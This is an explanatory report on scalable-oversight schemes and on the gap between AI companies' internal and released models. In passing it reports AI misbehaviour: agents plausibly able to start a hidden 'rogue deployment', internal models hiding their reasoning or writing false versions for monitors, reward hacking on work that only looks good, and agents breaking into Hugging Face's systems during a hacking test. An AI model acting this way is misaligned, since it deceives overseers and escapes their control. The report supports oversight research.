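Debate also depends on training working, which no theorem guarantees. Companies would have to train models to play close to optimally by having them debate each other many times, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that this process converges. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that in prover-estimator debate, Alice's average reward shows whether training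 has worked. The company running the training could use this as a check, but outsiders would have only the company's report of it.

### Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Some of debate's benefit in early experiments seems to have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not see. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not read the passage under discussion. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weaker judges on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. They found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Experiments that hide the passage from the judge therefore provide little evidence about how much more capable than the judge a debater can safely be.

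A wider gap need not make debate less helpful when the judge sees everything. Elasky and colleagues had models debate answers to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. On their own, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14.0 points over consultancy. With Opus 4.6 (60.5%) as debater and Opus 4.5 (28.8%) as judge, the increase was 15.7 points. On programming problems, where Qwen3.5-35B was only 13.2 points ahead of its judge, Qwen3-4B, the critic made no difference. The puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so the size of the gap was not the only difference between these pairs.

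Debate seemed to need both a critic better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and a judge that checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked much less on their own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues propose testing both conditions before anyone relies on debate. A university group could run that test on two released models in an afternoon or two, but testing an unreleased debater requires the company's cooperation.

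Nearly all the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the theorems, most of debate's power comes from many rounds that narrow a dispute to one small point. The experiments are good evidence that a single critique can help a weak judge, but they hardly test the longer process the theorems describe.

Which protocol works best can also depend on the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With the same advisers throughout, the collaborative procedure beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. This comparison used only one pair of advisers, because the judges did not differ significantly with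 the other pair. If the pattern holds more widely, an outside researcher who tests with a relatively strong judge would recommend debate to a company whose judge is too weak to benefit from it.

That comparison and the study by Carro and colleagues both changed only the judge. Keeping the debater fixed makes it easier to identify the cause of a difference, but it also means that neither study shows what happens when the company's model improves and the judge stays the same, as in the case of an undisclosed internal lead.

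### Weak-to-strong generalisation: a measure with the gap inside it

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on these labels, mistakes included, and checked whether it did better than the small model. The idea is that the large model already has the ability to do the task, and that it can learn which task people want done even from flawed labels.

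They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after learning from the small one, and "strong ceiling" is the same large model's score after learning from correct answers. If these scores are 60%, 75% and 90%, the large model has recovered 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, or half the gap.

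This measure requires knowing the oversight gap on the task, because that gap is its denominator. Suppose a company publishes the 60% and the 75% for an unreleased model but not the ceiling. If the ceiling is 80%, weak supervision has recovered three-quarters of the gap. If it is 95%, weak supervision has recovered only 43%. Measuring the ceiling requires fine-tuning the model on correct answers. With an unreleased model, only the developer can do that, unless it gives an outside evaluator the same access. Burns and colleagues note that there are no correct answers to train on for tasks that people cannot evaluate, so even the developer won't know the ceiling on those tasks.

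An outsider could instead measure recovery on released models and extrapolate to stronger ones, but in the 2023 results the trend differed by task. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. On 22 language benchmarks, larger students recovered more of the gap, often over 50% for the largest. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap with the same teacher. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, recovery was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. An outsider who did not know that a company's student model was larger would therefore underestimate recovery on the language benchmarks and overestimate it on chess.

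The best training method also changed with the gap. One method rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this increased the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On chess, going through two models of intermediate size worked better than training the largest one directly. The same approach produced only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on predicting preferences.

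Wide gaps also made it harder to know when to stop training. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell as the student picked up the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which real overseers of superhuman models would not have.

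Later studies haven't settled how recovery changes as the gap grows. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved more with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. But a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher also improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Those two pairs have similar size ratios, so the improvement must depend on more than the gap.

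Theory suggests that the student's advantage over its teacher depends on more than the capability gap. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, link the expected advantage to how much the two models' predictions differ. In one setting, a larger student helps because it ends up closer to the average of the many teachers that different training data could have produced, and averaging removes some of a single teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that the number of labelled examples should be neither too small nor too large. It cites experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more examples eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. An outsider who knew the exact capabilities of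 both models would therefore still need to know how much data the company used.

### Amplification: keeping each step small

Amplification is meant to prevent a wide gap from opening. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person and an untrained AI model. To answer a hard question, the person breaks it into easier ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. The person and the improved copies can now handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

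The overseer in this scheme is a person working with several copies of the model being overseen, so the overseer improves whenever the model does. At each point in training, the overseer should be only "modestly smarter" than a single copy of the model. The key assumption is that a coordinated group of copies does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues stress that the group doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together are just 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. On the definition used for other schemes, the oversight gap here is slightly negative, and whether it is negative matters more than how large it is.

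The developer controls the size of the steps by choosing how many subquestions the person may ask, how the person breaks up the problem and how often the model learns from the group. In the 2018 experiments, each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model and to a second model that imitated the person. The model learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, from 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a simple program stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real problems well enough.

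The small steps also depend on starting with a model that knows very little. A company today would more likely start with one that has already learned a great deal from text. If it then replaces that model with a much stronger one, a person aided by copies of the old model has to supervise the new one, and that first step is as large as the capability gap between the two models. The company could use copies of the new model as assistants instead, but then it would be relying on them before anyone has supervised them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified overseer also inspects the model whenever the target of training changes. Anyone assessing that version would need to ask the developer how much the model can change between inspections, because only the developer has that figure.

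Recursive reward modelling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), uses similar steps. People evaluate a system's work with help from AI systems trained earlier. Their evaluations become the reward for training the next system, which can then help with harder evaluations. The scheme works only if evaluating work with AI help is easier than doing it.

Keeping the steps small is harder here than when a model imitates its overseer. In the amplification experiments, the model was always somewhat less accurate than the group it was copying. A model trained for reward has no such limit, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including work that only appears good. This happened within a single training run in Wang's experiments with AI judges. The gap between system and evaluators can therefore grow during a step, and only someone watching the training would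 see it.

None of the theorems about debate uses the capability gap between judge and debaters as an input, so the objection is right about debate in that narrow respect. But the theorems depend on other unknowns, and several of these are harder for an outsider to obtain than a capability score would be, because they concern how a company trains and runs its models.

| Scheme | Does the oversight gap appear? | Hidden quantity that matters most |
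|---|---|---|
| Original debate | No, the debaters can be unlimitedly strong | Whether the two debaters are evenly matched |
| Doubly-efficient debate | No | Whether the honest debater can carry out the whole argument and predict human judgements |
| Prover-estimator debate | No, but the theorem compares the debaters' computation | How much computation each debater gets |
| A single critique for an AI judge | Only indirectly | How much better the critic is than the judge at spotting wrong answers |
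| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes, as the denominator of the measure | The strong ceiling |
| Amplification | Yes, but the developer tries to keep the overseer slightly ahead | How much the model changes between updates of the overseer |
| Recursive reward modelling | Yes, at each step | How far the system gets ahead of its assisted evaluators during training |
| Nested oversight, as Engels and colleagues calculate it | Yes, as a direct input | The ratings of the models in the chain |

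## How far ahead of released models are the models companies use internally?

An undisclosed internal lead of a few weeks does little harm to oversight research, but a lead of a year does a lot. Public evidence on the size of the lead is patchy and comes from companies' descriptions of their own models, one outside evaluator that has examined some of them, and employees who spoke anonymously to a journalist. Almost all the numbers concern Anthropic, and they date from 2026.

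### What companies said, from 2024 to spring 2026

In 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. She gave no measure of the gap, so even someone with access to the models could not have determined whether the claim was true.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better-documented case, though the evidence is again the company's own. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (2026), which covers its tests and risks, the company made an early version available to staff on 24 February. It had first spent 24 hours checking the model for signs that it might damage internal systems, which it had never done before an internal launch. The card came out on 7 April, after at least six weeks of internal use. A smaller group may have had the model earlier, because the review preceded only "widespread"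 use.

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, its previous best model, on 5 February. Outsiders testing it were therefore testing Anthropic's strongest model for at most 19 days.

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6. The phrase comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on dangerous capabilities that requires the company to publish an updated discussion of risk when it releases such a model. Putting a number on this judgement requires a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. The online analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Gaining eight points had previously taken roughly six months. These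 scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because Anthropic includes private benchmarks.

So for those six weeks Anthropic's internal lead was probably around eight points, assuming the early version was about as good as the one Anthropic later tested. The lead could have been larger. Anthropic says in the card that Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of its most objective tests, and that late in the process the company found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model.

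### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's pilot assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic staff already had Mythos Preview for the last three weeks of it. METR tested public models and the internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared. It could read the internal models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

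METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

This outside assessment covers internal models, but it measures risk. Its executive summary gives no capability score for any internal model and doesn't compare any of them with a released model. It does suggest a rough upper limit on the capabilities of all four companies' agents, since METR believed that none of them could keep a hidden operation going against serious countermeasures. Released models may have been just below that limit or far below it, so we can infer little from it about how far ahead the internal models were. METR also expected the agents to get substantially better at sustaining such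 operations within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

### Model 2, slightly ahead or well ahead

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August disclosed that its internal models were still ahead of its released ones. The report describes two internal models under code names. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, so it doesn't add to the lead, even though Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely. Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, for tasks that an AI system carries out over many steps, and for generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and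 told Axios that it was one of the exploratory versions the company routinely trains without intending to release them.

The size of the lead depends on the test. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Model 2 is only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

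Model 2's lead of 12.5 percentage points on the second test looks much more impressive than its 1.5-point lead on the first. But Mythos Preview, an older model, also beat Mythos 5 on the second test, scoring 54.8%, so the test is either noisy by a few points or measures something that doesn't rise steadily with general capability. Model 2 is still 8 percentage points ahead of Mythos Preview. Zvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give it a full set of general skills. That is speculation, but Anthropic's own remarks make it easier to believe that the usual tests miss something. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

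The research test is probably more relevant to oversight than the benchmark average. If an engineer reviews research code written by Model 2, the difficulty of her review depends on how good the model is at research, which its average across dozens of benchmarks measures only indirectly. Engels and colleagues found something similar in their games, where a gain in general ability improved performance by a different amount in each game.

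Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July, so its figures were already a month old when it came out. By the time outsiders first read about Model 2, its successor had finished training or was close to finishing.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. It names three recent unreleased models. The Indian Express (2026) gives the months in which their training ended: July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. (METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is older than ChatGPT's first anniversary.)

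By METR's main measurement, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or to 3.

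This is only partly an outside measurement, because the index is Anthropic's own and Anthropic supplied the scores. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and was free to draw its own conclusions. He said many of those conclusions match his, but this is weaker evidence than agreement from someone with different data would be. Readers also cannot follow all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

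METR gives two reasons why the 1.9 ratio could be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems may improve faster on these than on other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that divides by it.

The study also compares an unreleased model with an earlier one more directly, but the evidence is weak. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

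The size of the internal lead also depends on how long a company holds a model before releasing it. If Anthropic released every model on the day it finished training, its lead would be zero even if its scores began rising twice as fast. The 1.9 figure, if it is about right, indicates how much capability accumulates during each month that a model stays internal.

The cause of the acceleration affects how the lead will change. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Researchers told METR that the models mostly assist them and do not yet make the main contributions alone. If METR is right, a model can help produce its successor without ever being released. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop capabilities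 from advancing over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

### How missing models bend the trend

Before METR's study, the most recent public figure for the acceleration was 1.7, from the system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Infobae reports that METR attributes its higher estimate to including new models that Anthropic had not yet released. So outsiders relying on public data underestimated the trend as well as the current level.

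This does not happen automatically. Let I be the score of the best internal model, R the score of the best released one, and L the internal lead, so that R = I − L. Over any period,

growth in R = growth in I − growth in L

If the lead stays at five points all year, released models improve as fast as internal ones. An outsider who judges internal models by released ones then underestimates their level by five points but gets their rate of improvement right. If the lead grows from five points to eight over the year, she also underestimates the rate of improvement by three points a year, and her forecasts get worse the further ahead she looks.

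*Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's growth rate before Opus 4.5 as 15.5 points a year. Multiplying that by 1.7 gives roughly 26.4 points a year, and multiplying by 1.9 gives roughly 29.5. METR fitted its line to released and unreleased models together, not to the best internal models alone, so the three-point difference doesn't show how fast the internal lead has been growing. If the graph dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training, the unreleased models also appear earlier than they would if Anthropic had released them, which by itself makes the line steeper.

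Three points a year is also small beside the statistical uncertainty, since METR's interval runs from about 23 to 43 points a year. The estimate without the newest models lies well inside it. (The two estimates share most of their data, so the change between them is somewhat more informative than the width of the interval suggests.)

The unreleased models made a bigger difference to the shape of the curve. Zvi thinks their scores rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which growth returned to its old pace. He points out that one could still argue this from the released models alone. Starting from the same level, the old pace adds 15.5 points in the following year and the faster pace adds 29.5. Someone who believed in the single jump would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's models a year later by 14 points, nearly twice the leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos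 Preview.

Estimates over such short periods are fragile. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that growth after Opus 4.5 was 1.86 times the earlier rate, and that growth after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times the earlier rate. The second estimate differed only in starting the faster period one model later, which left very little data apart from the jump to Mythos Preview. Each new model at the end of a short series strongly affects the estimated trend, and the newest models are the ones a company is least likely to have released.

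Outside forecasts from earlier in the year were well below METR's figure. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5. These numbers may not all measure the same thing, so they are only roughly comparable.

### "Far more powerful"

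The strongest but least precise claim so far about the size of the lead comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. It cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. The article gives no benchmark scores, training dates or comparisons with particular released models.

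The number of sources is strong evidence that people inside the companies believe this. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because the two dozen sources have used the same few models and sat through the same discussions, so their accounts are not independent. Many of them are also worried about what their employers will do, which may have influenced who talked to a reporter and how they described the situation.

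Their claim can be true even though only 1.5 points separated Model 2 from Mythos 5 in the summer, because Models 3 and 4 came later. At about 30 points a year, Anthropic's best internal score would have risen by about ten points in the four months from mid-July to mid-November. Any improvement in Anthropic's released models over those months has to be subtracted from that gain. The lead in November could therefore have been anything from a couple of points to more than ten, and people would disagree about which leads in that range count as "far". Mills provides even less information about OpenAI.

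Mills also writes about a widening gap between what the best systems can do and how well people can control them. This differs from the oversight gap, which compares one capability with another. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for their monitors. A model that learned to do this would become harder to supervise even if its capability score and its overseer's stayed the same.

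Mills mentions two mathematical achievements as public signs of what unreleased models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic, helped by an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other problems.

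Some of these results have been checked more thoroughly than others. Mills reports that the mathematician presented a proof, but not that other mathematicians have confirmed it, so it should count as a claim for now. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem if someone mistranslated the original statement, but it rules out most ordinary errors. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain mistakes.

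A correct proof shows the minimum an internal model can do with the help and computation it had. It doesn't establish a lead over released models unless the best released model fails on the same problem with the same amount of computation. Without that comparison, some of the achievement may be due to better elicitation or to the mathematician's help.

### Months behind and points behind

People often describe a lead as a length of time, as in "the public is three months behind". Multiplying that time by the pace of progress gives the lead in capability. If models improve by 15 index points a year, a three-month lag is a lead of 3.75 points. At double that pace, the same lag is a lead of 7.5 points.

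| Lag | Lead at 15 points a year | Lead at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Three months | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 15 |

A company that always releases its models three months after finishing them would therefore double its internal lead by working faster, without becoming more secretive. To keep the lead at 3.75 points, it would have to cut the delay to about six and a half weeks. That could be difficult because more capable models tend to need more safety testing.

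Tracking only the lag can also mislead in the other direction, by making a constant lead look as if it is shrinking. Model 2's lead of 1.5 points is about five weeks of progress at the old pace and 18 days at the new one.

The multiplication assumes steady progress, and that assumption failed for Mythos Preview. Six weeks at the earlier rate would have given a lead of about 1.8 points, but the actual lead was about eight. The average pace is a reasonable guide in a typical month but not in the weeks after a breakthrough, when overseers are most likely to be unable to supervise the model well.

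"Three months behind" can mean that the company finished its best model three months ago, or that released models will need three more months to catch up. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, so the gap grows every day by the first measure. It shrinks by the second measure as Anthropic releases other models, and eventually reaches zero.

These figures can't be used directly in the equations of Engels and colleagues, which use Chatbot Arena ratings. But if the two scales rise roughly in proportion, their formula implies that doubling a hidden gain squares the factor by which it divides the overseer's odds of success. For example, if a three-month lag at the old pace halves the overseer's odds, the same lag at double the pace cuts them to a quarter. This applies when the overseer is a person or an already released model.

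### Does the lead close at release?

One could object that outside researchers only have to wait. The public learned about Mythos Preview after six weeks, and a six-week delay would hardly matter in a field where papers take months to write.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic says its scaling policy did not require this restriction. University researchers could read the model's scores but could not run it.

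A general release can close the internal lead on some tasks and leave it open on others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes Fable 5, which the public can use, and Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests because its filters recognise such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. A researcher who uses Fable 5 as the strong model in an experiment on spotting planted vulnerabilities could therefore be testing her monitor on Opus 4.8 instead.

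Anthropic released the next version on 1 September, again in two forms with different safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes both as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model "we have released". Anthropic's internal lead in cybersecurity may have been small that day when measured against Mythos 5.1, but outsiders can only measure it against whichever version they can get.

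Model 2 is the clearest counterexample, since Anthropic had no plans to release it. The objection still partly applies, because another released model can overtake an unreleased one. Model 2's lead on the index was only 1.5 points, and Anthropic may have released a model that closed the gap within weeks. The lead on the research test could last longer, since customers have little use for a model that is good at replacing Anthropic's researchers, and the company has less reason to sell one.

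The delay may also be longest for the models with the largest leads. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing it in September, which narrowed the lead. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have since been debating whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Under one proposal, outsiders would get products built on the best models. They could see some of what a model can do, but might not be able to run their own oversight experiments on it.

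Delaying training, by contrast, shrinks the internal lead if the company keeps to its release schedule. Anthropic told Mills that it had held up the early training of a recent model to improve security. Readers can therefore infer little about the lead from news that a company is "slowing down" unless they know whether it has slowed training or release.

Short leads can also add up to a nearly continuous one. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about four months. If Anthropic took six weeks to release something comparable to each one, it had an internal lead for nearly that whole period.

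Waiting for a model's release also doesn't help with problems that occur before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Companies have to supervise unreleased models from the first day they use them, and outside researchers can test whether that supervision was adequate only once they have access to the models.

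## How much can the way a model is run change what it can do?

An outsider with access to a company's best model still has to run it as well as the company does to get the same results. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of puzzle tests for AI, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test. The test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares how efficiently it plays with how efficiently people do. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

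The trained model was the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that passes a model its task, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons, but the difference is just as striking at equal settings:

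| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra beat its best score in the standard harness, even though the run cost less. A measure of the model alone, such as log-perplexity (its average error in predicting the next piece of text), would be the same in both setups.

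People easily mistake a change of harness for a better model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a comparison that spread after Astra's launch set Astra's score of 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the standard one, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the change of harness accounted for about 37 of the 92 points of apparent progress.

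*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had publicly described both features of the better harness five weeks earlier. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Its oldest moves also dropped out of view as the record grew. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later result for Astra is consistent with this finding. Any customer can use these settings, but customers can't read the reasoning that the settings preserve.

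### Measuring the gains in training computation

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into training computation. If an enhancement makes a model trained with computation C perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with a larger amount C′, its compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

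One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the fine-tuning helped more on those questions than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used to train the original small model.

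Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and do not have high confidence in any single figure. The gains can also be limited to certain tasks. The extra training that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language tests.

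In August 2025, Epoch AI applied the same unit to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It estimated that their advantage on mathematics and science questions was equivalent to roughly ten times the training computation, with individual estimates between 1 and 100 times. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from thinking for longer. This split assumes the model differed from its predecessor only in having that training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but cannot confirm.

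### Prompts, tools and harnesses

Prompting is the easiest elicitation method to copy. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step improved its results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training computation would. Many current models do this without being asked, so that gain is built in, but other prompting choices still have smaller effects. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on the prompt's wording and similar settings. A customer can try any prompt but doesn't know which ones the company's staff use.

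Evidence on programming harnesses is mixed. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much recent progress came from Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and that METR misses this progress because it tests models in its own software.

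In February 2026, METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in METR's general harnesses. When METR randomly resampled its data many times, Claude Code came out ahead of the general harness in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed the result.

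The forum post is therefore probably wrong about those two models on METR's tasks, though its point may hold for work in which a person checks in often, which is what the commercial harnesses are mainly for. The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a good general harness loses little performance, while one that discards the model's reasoning can lose a lot. Outsiders can avoid discarding the reasoning once someone has pointed out the problem. They can also buy Claude Code and Codex, but not the private tools that a company's staff have built around its own code and data.

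### Computation per task

More computation lets a model explore for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the harness summarised earlier material when the record grew too long.

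On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, raising the token budget from the usual 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the test used only 12 problems. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, added only 0.3 points, because evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens there. An outsider using the customary budgets would therefore measure a model's ability fairly accurately on SWE-Bench Pro but underestimate it substantially on Humanity's Last Exam.

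The effect is larger on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a cybersecurity task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

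FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and models must submit their proofs in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra solved two of them with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, while four other models solved none.

Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Each new solution cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped those attempts. Chance also played a part, since Astra solved two of these problems in only one of three attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Because Epoch AI varied the set-up as well as the budget, the three extra solutions don't give a clean estimate of the effect of the larger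 budgets.

Epoch AI published its code, and OpenAI sells Astra to ordinary customers, so an outsider with the money could repeat all this. A university group is unlikely to spend $220,000 testing one model on one benchmark, and then do it again for the next model. OpenAI pays only its own costs for the same computation.

### Many attempts at once

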